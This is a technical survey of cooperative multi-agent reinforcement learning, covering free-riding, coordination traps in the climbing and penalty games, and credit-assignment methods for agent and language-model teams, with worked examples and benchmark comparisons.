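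To check that free-riding increases an agent's own reward, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward so that they would clean. An agent earned more by staying among the apples as long as enough others cleaned. Without these changes, agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to reach a good outcome for the group.

Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were trained to maximise. Their method, inequity aversion, comes from a model of human behaviour in economics, and it subtracts points when an agent's recent earnings differ from the others':

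$$u_i = r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(\bar r_j-\bar r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(\bar r_i-\bar r_j,0)$$

Here r is the reward from the game and r̄ is a running total in which older rewards fade. The α term penalises an agent for being behind, a rough model of envy, and the β term penalises it for being ahead, a rough model of guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, an agent whose running total is 10 above everyone else's loses half a point at every step.

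In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. Guilt therefore works partly by giving agents an early signal of a harm that would otherwise appear much later, so the method addresses a learning problem as well as an incentive problem.

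Envy did not help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

Guilt helped the group succeed but made the guilty agents easy to exploit. It worked only when most of the population had it, since a selfish agent can benefit from the cleaning that guilty agents do. In a separate test, two players were in different rooms, and one could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to the other. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, even though doing so could only reduce their own earnings. An owner whose agent competes with other firms' agents would have little reason to train it this way.

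Hughes and colleagues left out a comparison with a shared reward, partly because it would assume away the question of how individuals come to cooperate. A designer who controls every agent therefore can't tell from their results whether guilt would work better than sharing the points. Du and colleagues note that individual rewards are easier to learn from but create social dilemmas. In Radke and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, sharing rewards worked well for teams of two and four.

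### A public-goods reward for language models

A public good is something that benefits everyone, whoever paid for it. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, treat a team's answer as a public good and design a reward that is meant to make every language model contribute. They call the scheme MAC-SPGG and presented it at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. The models write one after another, and each sees either the previous model's text or all the earlier ones. Agent i's reward is

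$$R_i=-\ell_i+\frac{\rho}{N}\,C-P\cdot\mathbf 1[C<B]+\gamma_c\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C$$

where cᵢ is the score that an evaluator gives to agent i's text and ℓᵢ is the cost of producing it, for example in tokens. C is the team's final score, which is the score of the last agent's text. Each agent receives a share ρ/N of C, pays a penalty P if C falls below a threshold B, and earns a bonus, with weight γ_c, that grows with both its own score and the team's.

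The equilibrium argument works backwards from the last agent. If an extra point of quality always brings this agent more than it costs, the agent contributes as much as it can. The second-to-last agent can predict this and faces the same calculation, and so on back to the first. According to the theorem, if the penalty is large enough, the game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind, in which every agent contributes and the team succeeds.

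The theorem also requires ρ to be greater than N times the highest marginal cost. In the team of ten workers, the marginal cost at full effort is 1, so each worker's share of an extra unit of output would have to be worth more than the whole unit, which is the old remedy of paying everyone the full output. Under that condition nobody gains by free-riding even without the bonus or the penalty, so the theorem doesn't show that either solves the problem.

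The theorem also doesn't fully match the scheme. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) released an earlier version under the same title. Its proof treats the final score as the sum of all the contributions, but its definition uses only the last agent's score. If the last model ignores an earlier draft, improving that draft doesn't raise C, and only the bonus rewards the improvement. The bonus formula also varies: the 2026 version multiplies an agent's score by the team's, the 2025 definition squares the agent's score, and the 2025 proof multiplies it by the previous agent's score.

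The theorem also assumes that language models never give an empty answer, so every contribution is positive from the start. The reasoner in ReMA is a counterexample, because it learned to send blank replies.

Liang and colleagues also computed an equilibrium for three agents, with ρ = 1.8 and γ_c = 1.5. The agents contribute 0.267, 1 and 1, whereas in the proof they all contribute the maximum. If each unit of contribution costs 1, an agent gets back 1.8/3 = 0.6 of each unit it contributes and loses 0.4. For each unit the second agent contributes, the bonus in the proof gives it 1.5 times the first agent's contribution. This covers the second agent's loss once the first agent contributes 0.4/1.5 = 0.267, so the first agent contributes just enough to get the second to contribute. The example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, which would require ρ to be above 3, and the result is partial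 free-riding.

Liang and colleagues combined SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). The best version of the team answered 75% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 70% for the best single model. It scored 95% against 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best version scored 73.8% against 72.6%. These leads are small, and the MMLU test had only 100 questions. The version that did best on programming scored just 69% on MMLU.

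The differences are larger between results with and without the scheme. The table gives accuracy in per cent when each model sees only the previous model's text. For reference, it also includes a single Qwen3 model given worked examples in its prompt.

| System | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3 | 67 | 92 |
| Three Qwen3 models, without the scheme | 71 | 77 |
| Three Qwen3 models, with the scheme | 78 | 94 |
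| Mixed team, without the scheme | 72 | 79 |
| Mixed team, with the scheme | 78 | 93 |

On GSM8K, three Qwen3 models run in sequence without the scheme score 15 points lower than one model alone. The scheme adds 14 to 17 points, but most of this gain only makes up for that loss.

The order of the models also matters. When each model saw only the previous text, teams that ended with the small SmolLM2 scored 48% to 56% on MMLU, while the other orders scored 74% to 78%. This gap is expected if the outcome depends mainly on the last agent, and it is hard to reconcile with a proof in which contributions add up.

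The training also gave the models little opportunity to free-ride. Liang and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained small networks, only on summarising news articles, to choose six settings for each model, such as the randomness of its output and its maximum length. An agent could learn to write less, but not to copy its partner or leave a hard step to someone else. They also didn't train the same networks on the final score alone for comparison, so the gains could have come from better settings rather than from the incentives in the reward.

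## Why teams settle for a safe but worse plan

A team can do badly even when every agent is working and none would gain individually by doing less, as with the two robots that leave the heavy box alone. A robot that goes to the heavy box usually finds no partner there, while one that carries light boxes scores regardless of what its partner does, so both learn to carry light boxes.

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016) define it in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* as a team preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's part in the worse one does better when its partner could take any action.

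### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that researchers still use to test for the problem. One agent picks a row of a table while the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the chosen cell as their reward.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
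| Row 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| Row 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Column average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The highest possible reward is 11. But early in training each agent's partner acts almost at random, so the row agent earns an average of −6.33 from row 3 and 3.67 from row 1. For the same reason, the column agent does best with column 3. The two agents therefore start with a reward of 5.

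Claus and Boutilier's agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Once the row agent has settled on row 1, the column agent learns that column 2 gives a reward of 6 and switches to it. The row agent then learns that row 2 gives 7 against column 2 and switches too. They stop there because if either agent moved alone, to row 3 or to column 1, the team's reward would fall by 37 points.

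The agents end up in row 2 even though it has the worst average reward. They first favour row 1 because it is safe, and small improvements from there lead to the reward of 7 rather than 11.

How sure of its partner would the row agent have to be to choose row 3? Suppose the column agent plays column 1 with probability p and column 2 otherwise. The three rows then earn, on average,

$$\text{row 1: } 6-6p \qquad \text{row 2: } 7-37p \qquad \text{row 3: } 41p-30$$

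Row 3 is best only when p is above 36/47 (about 77%), and row 2 only when p is below 1/31 (about 3%). So even the step from 6 to 7 isn't worthwhile until the column agent has almost stopped trying column 1.

### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier's other game has a reward table with rows (10, 0, k), (0, 2, 0) and (k, 0, 10), where k is zero or negative. Against a random partner, the first and last actions average (10 + k)/3 and the middle one averages 2/3, so the middle one looks best once k is below −8. At k = −100, the other two average −30. Claus and Boutilier found that the harsher the penalty, the less often the agents reached 10. Two outcomes give 10, so agents that both aim for 10 can still get k if they aim for different ones.

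Teams can settle for a worse plan even without large penalties. In a game from Wei and Luke with the reward rows (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7), the row averages are 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so agents that choose by average reward settle on 7 instead of 10.

Each agent does need at least three actions, as Wei and Luke point out. Suppose each has two, the best outcome pays 10, the outcome where both choose the other action pays z, and the two mismatches pay x and y. Against a random partner, the row agent is misled only if y + z > 10 + x, and the column agent only if x + z > 10 + y. Adding these gives z > 10, which contradicts the assumption that 10 is the best outcome. So random play can mislead one of the agents but not both. (The stag hunt, a well-known game with two actions, can mislead both players because their payoffs differ.)

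### Why more data does not help

Suppose the agents have settled on the plan that earns 7, and each still picks an action at random in one round out of ten. The column agent then plays column 2 in 28 rounds out of 30 and each of the other two columns in one. Row 3 earns an average of −27.6 against this partner. The row agent's estimate of row 3 is already accurate, and longer training only brings it closer to −27.6.

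Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could see each other's choices and learned a separate value for each of the nine outcomes, but these agents did not do much better. Such an agent can learn that one outcome gives a reward of 11, but it chooses a row by weighting each outcome by how often its partner has played that column, which gives nearly the same averages as before. Claus and Boutilier argue that both types of agent almost surely reach an equilibrium if exploration fades in the right way, though it may not be the best one.

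A centralised critic has the same limitation. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a centralised critic cannot fix the coordination problems of decentralised learners, because centralised and decentralised critics based on the agents' histories give the same updates on average. In the climbing game, the critic can learn that row 3 and column 1 together give a reward of 11. But the row agent has to choose without knowing the column, so its update averages the critic's values over the column agent's choices.

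A single controller that chose both the row and the column would not have this difficulty. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a common-payoff game is an ordinary single-agent problem for a central planner, but not for agents that learn separately. Methods such as QMIX, which build the team's value from one value per agent, are also limited in which payoff tables they can represent.

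### Giving less weight to bad results

An agent can discount a low reward that its partner may have caused. The most extreme version of this is distributed Q-learning, proposed by Lauer and Riedmiller in 2000, which raises an action's estimated value when a reward exceeds it and never lowers it. In the climbing game, the estimates become 6, 7 and 11 for the three rows and 11, 7 and 5 for the columns, so both agents choose correctly.

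Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It lowers its estimates too, but more slowly than it raises them:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \begin{cases}\alpha\,(r-Q) & \text{if } r \ge Q\\ \beta\,(r-Q) & \text{if } r < Q\end{cases} \qquad \beta<\alpha$$

Suppose α is ten times β and the partner acts at random. The estimate for row 3 settles, on average, at 6.67, where ten times the upward pull from the 11 balances the downward pulls from the 0 and the −30. Row 1 settles at 5.42 and row 2 at 3.33, so row 3 now looks best. With a random partner, row 3 looks best whenever α is more than seven times β.

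Lenient learning changes over time. Wei and Luke's version always accepts a reward that is at least as high as the current estimate, but accepts a lower one only with probability

$$1-e^{-1/(\theta T)}$$

where θ sets the overall leniency and T is a temperature that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent tries the action. With θ = 1, the agent at first accepts 2% of low rewards. After about 640 tries it accepts 39%, and eventually nearly all of them. The idea is to ignore failures while the partner is still acting foolishly and to take them seriously once it has learned.

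### When rewards are random

That gradual change matters because a high reward can come from luck. Wei and Luke used two versions of the climbing game that randomise rewards but keep each outcome's average the same. In one, the outcome worth 7 pays either 14 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that remembers only its best results values that outcome at 14, which is more than 11. In the other version, every outcome is random: the 11 becomes 10 or 12, the 7 is again 14 or 0, and each −30 becomes 5 or −65.

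The table shows how many runs out of 10,000 ended at the best joint action. Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game.

| Method | Fixed rewards | One random outcome | All outcomes random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

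All three remedies solve the original game, but only lenient learning still works when every reward is random. Its early optimism leads both agents to try the risky actions together often enough to keep choosing them. When lenient learning later begins averaging rewards, the estimate of 14 falls back towards 7, while the risky action's average stays near 11 because the partner now cooperates. SOoN, which considers how often an action's highest reward recurs, did about as well, with 9,995 and 8,723 successes in the two random versions.

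### Optimistic policy gradients

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, brought the same idea to multi-agent PPO. They replace every negative advantage with zero:

$$\hat A \;\rightarrow\; \max(\hat A, 0)$$

Training then makes successful actions more likely and never directly makes failed ones less likely. When both agents act at random, the average payoff in the climbing game is −3.44. If that is the baseline, row 3 has an average advantage of −2.89 before the change and 5.96 after it, compared with 7.11 for row 1. Training still reinforces row 1 more strongly at first, but it no longer eliminates row 3. Once the team improves and the baseline reaches 6, a payoff of 6 no longer has a positive advantage, while a payoff of 11 still does.

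Zhao and colleagues ran both games for 25 rounds, so the best possible scores are 275 for the climbing game and 250 for the penalty game. Their method reached both, at every penalty they tried down to −100. Ordinary multi-agent PPO scored 175 in the climbing game, or 7 per round. In the penalty game it scored 250 with no penalty, but only 50, or 2 per round, with penalties of −25 or worse. HATRPO, a related method, scored 150 in the climbing game, or 6 per round.

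The method also did better than strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. Most of the tasks involved simulated robots with several controllers or cooks sharing a kitchen. On the robot tasks it learned more slowly at first, because it discards information from failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues prove that the new update leaves an optimal policy unchanged, but not that training will find one. They did not test random rewards, which they acknowledge could mislead the method.

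Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a firmer mathematical basis. Instead of an action's average reward, their agents use

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa r}\big]$$

which gives high rewards extra weight and approaches the plain average as κ goes to 0. With κ = 0.2 and a random partner, the rows of the climbing game would be worth 4.26, 2.61 and 6.03. Their own test of the trap was a small grid in which the best meeting point is next to penalties of −10 and a worse one is safe. The ordinary method mostly settled at the safe point, and the optimistic one mostly at the best point. That test used exact calculations, not samples. When agents had to learn from experience to balance a ball on a table, the gain was slight: the best optimistic version averaged 169.2, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and ordinary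 Q-learning 167.1, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 4.1.

With neural networks, optimism can also make Q-learning overestimate its values. In the kitchen tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that the most optimistic hysteretic learners had the highest estimates and the worst performance. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses overestimation by averaging the value of the next step over joint actions close to the apparent best. Methods with this change performed as well as or better than the originals across StarCraft battles, movement tasks and matrix games. However, overestimation is a different problem from relative overgeneralisation. In a repeated matrix game, the next step is the same whatever the agents have just done, so a better estimate of its value does not make 11 look more attractive than 7.

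### Exploring together

Exploring more is not enough, because the agents explore separately. In the example where each acts at random one round in ten, they try row 3 and column 1 together once in 900 rounds on average. If they explored in the same rounds but still picked their actions independently, row 3 would average −6.33 in those rounds. Zhao and colleagues tested two general exploration methods, MAVEN and NA-MAPPO, and both ended up with a reward of 7 in the climbing game and 2 in the penalty game with large penalties.

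Agents do better when they aim for a promising joint action and judge the result as a joint action. Claus and Boutilier tried this in the penalty game with the agents that learned all nine values. Agents that rated each action by its best possible outcome did poorly, because they could aim for different joint actions worth 10. When they also considered how likely their partner was to match them, they reached 10 every time. In a box-pushing task that penalised robots for pushing alone, CMAE, which trains a separate policy just for exploring, and the optimistic method both achieved the best possible score of 1.6, while multi-agent PPO scored 0. But CMAE stores a table of values, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

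A designer can sometimes remove the safe option instead. Without row 1 and column 3, each agent in the climbing game has only two actions. Against a random partner, row 3 averages −9.5 and row 2 averages −11.5, and columns 1 and 2 have the same two averages, respectively. Both agents would therefore start by moving towards the payoff of 11. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take the non-cooperative option whenever a task allows it. It also proposes a generator of training layouts that certifies what cooperation each layout involves.

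### Optimism depends on the partner

An optimistic agent assumes its partner will eventually learn to coordinate with it, which is reasonable only if the partner learns in a similar way. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner in the climbing game, the pair found the best outcome in 27 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,999 for two lenient learners. A lenient learner paired with a distributed Q-learner found it in 9,933 runs, but in only 2 when the rewards were fully random.

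*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents that will meet unfamiliar partners be trained to be robust to changes in their partner's behaviour. It shows that in collaborative games, risk-averse agents can reach better equilibria than the standard Nash equilibria, with less or no free-riding. In the climbing game, the worst payoff is 0 for row 1 and −30 for row 3, so an agent that knows nothing about its partner has good reason to play row 1.

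## Giving each agent its own credit, and whether it is needed

A shared reward does not show which agent earned it. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate each agent's contribution and train the agent on that estimate instead. In 2026, however, two groups trained teams of language models on a single team-level advantage, and the teams still learned to work together.

The methods are easiest to compare on a small example. Two agents share a task that earns a reward of 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if both idle.

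### Difference rewards

A difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action:

$$D_i = R(\mathbf a) - R(\mathbf a_{-i}, d_i)$$

Here **a** is the joint action, **a**₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and dᵢ is the default action, such as idling. If one agent works and the other idles, the worker gets 1 − 0 = 1 and the idler gets 0. If both work, each gets 1 − 1 = 0, because the task would have succeeded without that agent's work.

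Giving two workers no reward for a success is the right incentive, though it looks unfair, because the second worker added nothing. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes two criteria for such rewards that Wolpert and Tumer set out in 2001. The first is that, with the teammates' actions held fixed, the reward should rank an agent's actions in the same order as the team's reward. Difference rewards always meet this criterion, because the term they subtract doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The second is that the reward should vary as little as possible with what the teammates do. In the earlier game where each agent picks 0 or 1 and all share the sum, a default of 0 makes the difference reward equal to the agent's own pick. An agent with 100 teammates then needs one trial of each action instead of 200.

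The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so it is only a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. Difference rewards therefore reduce noise but don't get a team out of a local optimum. A shot by the weaker footballer still yields the team 0.2 fewer goals than a pass, and row 3 of the climbing game still looks worse than row 1 against a random partner.

The main practical difficulty is that calculating each agent's credit requires the reward for an outcome that never happened. A simulator can often supply that reward, but a human judge would have to score an extra, hypothetical outcome for every agent.

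### A critic that fills in the missing reward

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, gets the missing reward from a critic. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Its advantage for agent i is

$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},a')\big)$$

where Q is the critic's estimate of the team's return. The second term replaces the fixed default with an average over everything agent i's policy might have done, while the teammates' actions stay the same. If each agent in the example works half the time, an agent that works beside an idle partner has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that idles beside an idle partner has −0.5. An agent whose partner works gets 0 whatever it does.

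The critic has to estimate the value of every joint action, and Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions.

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) add in *TAR²* that counterfactual methods usually assume frequent feedback and struggle when rewards are rare or late. Their method trains a network to divide the final reward among agents and time steps. But every share is a positive fraction of that reward, so an agent that hindered a successful team still receives some credit.

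### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of how partners should divide what they earn together. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time in a random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the result improves when it joins:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Big(v\big(B_\sigma\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_\sigma\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over all n! orders σ in which n agents can join, and B_σ is the group that joins before agent i in that order. The function v gives the result when only the agents in a group act and the rest take their default action. When both agents in the example work, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each agent is first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1/2.

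The table compares the three rules. The COMA column assumes an accurate critic and agents that work half the time.

| What the agents do | Team reward | Difference rewards | COMA | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Only the first works | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Shapley values always add up to the team's result, measured from the result when nobody acts. This makes them attractive for dividing credit, but they work less well as incentives. Suppose a team of two gets 1 if either agent works, and each agent that works loses 0.2. With difference rewards, an agent whose partner already works would get 0 − 0.2 for working, so it idles and the team is left with 0.8. With Shapley values, it would get 0.5 − 0.2, so both work and the team is left with 0.6.

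In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley credit for teams of language models. They write that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing, but in the example each duplicate earns half the reward.

Their proposal includes a practical way to simulate a missing agent, which is to replay the original conversation up to that agent's first turn, then have the others write new messages while the missing agent stays silent or gives a standard reply. They have not tested it. Computing exact Shapley values requires a result for every subset of the team, which means 512 results for nine agents and about a million for twenty. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the notorious instability of earlier Shapley methods to training a network to predict all these results.

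### Splitting the value function

Value decomposition assigns credit indirectly. Each agent learns a value Qᵢ for its own actions, and training fits a combination of these values to the team's return. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, use a sum. QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the total:

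$$\text{VDN: } Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) \qquad\quad \text{QMIX: } Q_{\text{tot}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n;\,s),\quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

Both rules are designed to let the agents act separately after training. If every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team takes the joint action with the highest total value.

A sum cannot represent the two-agent example. If all four joint actions are equally common in training, the best-fitting sum gives 0.25 when neither agent works, 0.75 when one does and 1.25 when both do, while the true rewards are 0, 1 and 1. A monotonic combination such as min(1, Q₁ + Q₂) fits these rewards exactly, with each Qᵢ equal to 1 for working and 0 for idling.

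If the task instead succeeds only when exactly one agent works, perhaps because two would collide in a doorway, no monotonic combination can represent the payoff table. If the first agent's value for working is at least as high as its value for idling, the total when both work must be at least as high as the total when only the second works, but the true rewards are 0 and 1. If its value for working is lower, the total when only the first agent works can't exceed the total when neither works, but the true rewards are 1 and 0. In general, a monotonic combination can represent a payoff table only if, for any two actions of an agent, one is at least as good as the other whatever the partners do.

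The climbing game also breaks this rule. Row 3 earns more than row 1 against column 1 (11 to 0) but less against column 2 (−30 to 6). A sum of per-agent values fitted to random play estimates the best outcome at −9.2 instead of 11. Its highest estimate, 8.8, is for the pair of safe actions, which earns 5.

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) tested sums of this kind on six-agent games in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one game, the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and 0 otherwise. During random play, the team earns 0.19 on average when a given agent sends and 0.94 when that agent stays idle, so a sum of individual values favours having nobody send. Every decomposition they tried overvalued that outcome, including those with a separate term for each pair or trio of agents. In a six-agent climbing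 game, only the version with a term for every pair ranked the best joint action correctly. They did not test QMIX, but the doorway argument also applies to the telegram game.

### Counterfactual credit for language models

A language model's action is a whole text, so a critic that covers every joint action is out of the question. COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, gets by without one. It is for teams that work in a fixed order, where each agent reads what the earlier ones wrote. The credit it aims for is the change in the team's expected reward when agent k acts:

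$$A_k=\mathbb E[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb E[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

Suppose the two agents in the example act in turn, and each works half the time whatever the other does. The chance of success starts at 75%. If the first agent works, the chance rises to 100%, so its credit is 0.25 and the second agent's is 0. If the first idles, the chance falls to 50%, so its credit is −0.25, and the second then gets 0.5 for working or −0.5 for idling. But if the second agent always works when the first idles, the task succeeds either way and the first agent's credit is 0. An agent's credit therefore includes its effect on the agents after it.

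COSAC estimates this credit in three steps:

1. The team makes a batch of attempts, and the scoring rule grades each one once.
2. A regression fits the reward as a sum of separate contributions, R ≈ Σφₖ(aₖ). For free text, COSAC first sorts each agent's outputs into groups with similar meaning, and each group counts as an action.
3. For every agent in every attempt, the later agents write a few new continuations. The fitted sum, rather than the real scoring rule, predicts the rewards for these.

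The resulting estimate has a direct and an indirect part:

$$\hat A_k=\underbrace{\hat\varphi_k(a_k)-\mathbb E[\hat\varphi_k]}_{\text{own contribution}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\big(\mathbb E[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{\le k}]-\mathbb E[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{<k}]\big)}_{\text{effect on later agents}}$$

The averages in the first part and in the last term are over what agent k might have done, given the actions before it.

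The sum in step 2 has the same weakness as VDN. In the example, it estimates that working adds 0.5 whatever the partner does, so it gives the second of two workers a credit of 0.25 instead of 0. Deshmukh and colleagues show how much this can matter in a two-agent game whose reward depends only on whether the two choices match in parity. Regret, the average shortfall from the best possible reward during training, was 0.144 with separate contributions, worse than the 0.104 with a plain team-level advantage. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced it to 0.084, but the number of these terms grows quickly with team size.

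In simulated choice problems with up to ten agents, individual credit became more useful as the team grew. With two agents, a team-level advantage had slightly lower regret than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125). With four the two were about equal, and with ten COSAC had the lower regret (0.102 against 0.125). C3, which replays the later agents and scores every replay with the real reward, had the highest regret, at 0.273. All the methods were given the same number of reward evaluations, so C3 could make fewer updates.

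The evidence from language models is thinner. In one test, four small Qwen3 models answered science questions in turn and received a reward for correct consensus. COSAC's reward averaged 0.721 over training and ended at 0.910, compared with 0.663 and 0.838 for the team-level advantage. When the reward was for individual correctness, the team-level advantage finished slightly ahead, 0.922 to 0.903. The test used only ten questions, which Deshmukh and colleagues chose because the agents disagreed on them at first.

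They also trained a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finaliser on ten coding tasks. COSAC's average reward during training was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for the other method, which cuts the shortfall from the maximum of 1 by 61%. But one task accounts for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction is 24%. In 22 of the 30 comparisons, both methods ended with the same reward. COSAC also ran at four times its usual learning rate, to offset its smaller advantage values. The benefit was therefore mostly faster learning on a few tasks. Each round of 12 attempts needed up to 192 extra continuations, but no further runs of the unit tests.

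SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), is for a planner that gives subtasks to workers with search tools. A worker's credit is the score of the attempt minus the score with that worker's part masked out. This is a difference reward, so two workers who each find the answer both get 0 from it. The formula is simpler than sampling different coalitions, which is how *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit methods, describes SHARP. Although SHARP has "Shapley" in its name, it needs one extra result per worker, whereas exact Shapley values need one for every subset. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits. Every agent also gets the team's reward and a bonus for valid tool calls.

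With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four search and question-answering benchmarks. MATPO, which gives every agent the same reward, averaged 30.81, and a single trained agent averaged 27.89. SHARP's lead over MATPO is under two points, and some of it may come from the bonus for tool calls.

Some methods use a language model to assign credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes LLM-MCA, in which a model reads the whole interaction and assesses each agent's contribution, and QLLM, in which a model writes a program that computes the credit. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw when a second model scored each turn is a reason to be cautious about these methods.

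### Avalon-M1: nine agents and one advantage

The case against individual credit predates language models. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent PPO with shared weights, trained only on the team's reward, matched specialised credit methods on StarCraft battles in 2020, and that multi-agent PPO did so in 2022. Developers of language models have still been wary of training agents together. The Kimi K2.5 team, for example, trained only the agent in charge and froze its sub-agents, citing ambiguous credit and instability.

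Zarov and colleagues trained every agent. The agents are copies of one 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, organised as a small company. One copy is the chief executive, which can hire up to eight others as specialists and writes their job descriptions. All the agents share files and a message board, and can read one another's work in full.

The model learned from 38,374 examples written by another model, then trained for 200 steps on 147 types of task. Sixteen attempts at a task form a group. Training adds up everything an organisation earned before a deadline, compares the total with the group's average, and applies the resulting advantage to every token its members wrote. The deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five, makes parallel work worthwhile because an organisation that divides a long job can earn more before time runs out.

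The recipe also penalises an organisation for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allows, and it excludes an agent's text from training when the agent gets stuck repeating itself. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches, which grew from 200 to 900 groups per step.

Over the 200 steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, across single agents and organisations of different sizes. After training, an organisation with eight specialists scored higher than a single copy of the model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same base model but no such training, lost 2.7 points when it worked as an organisation. The training probably taught Avalon-M1-Mini something about teamwork, although Zarov and colleagues note that Nemotron may have had trouble with unfamiliar tools instead.

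Much of the gain comes from using more computation. Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation, and it recovered about four fifths of the gain. In another comparison, eight agents worked separately and a ninth copy chose the best answer. The average score with this method was within a point of the organisation's. The table shows results on four of the benchmarks, in per cent.

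| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Finding information (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The organisation's clearest advantage is speed. By a standardised estimate of running time, it reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent with equal tokens, and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents.

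No single-agent control was trained on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. About 90% of the training tokens came from organisations, so the single agent in these comparisons had much less practice working alone.

### s³: teams without roles

*s³* does include that control, on a smaller scale. Each team is four copies of one model, with no leader, roles or turn order. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send and read messages. The team's reward, as described earlier, is 1 if any agent succeeds, minus up to 0.25 for the tokens used. Eight teams attempt each problem, and every token gets its team's advantage, as in Avalon-M1.

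In the first task, each agent holds a private number, and at least one agent must submit the full sorted list. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started at 1.6% success and reached 93% after training. The same model reached only 35% when trained to imitate its own successful teams.

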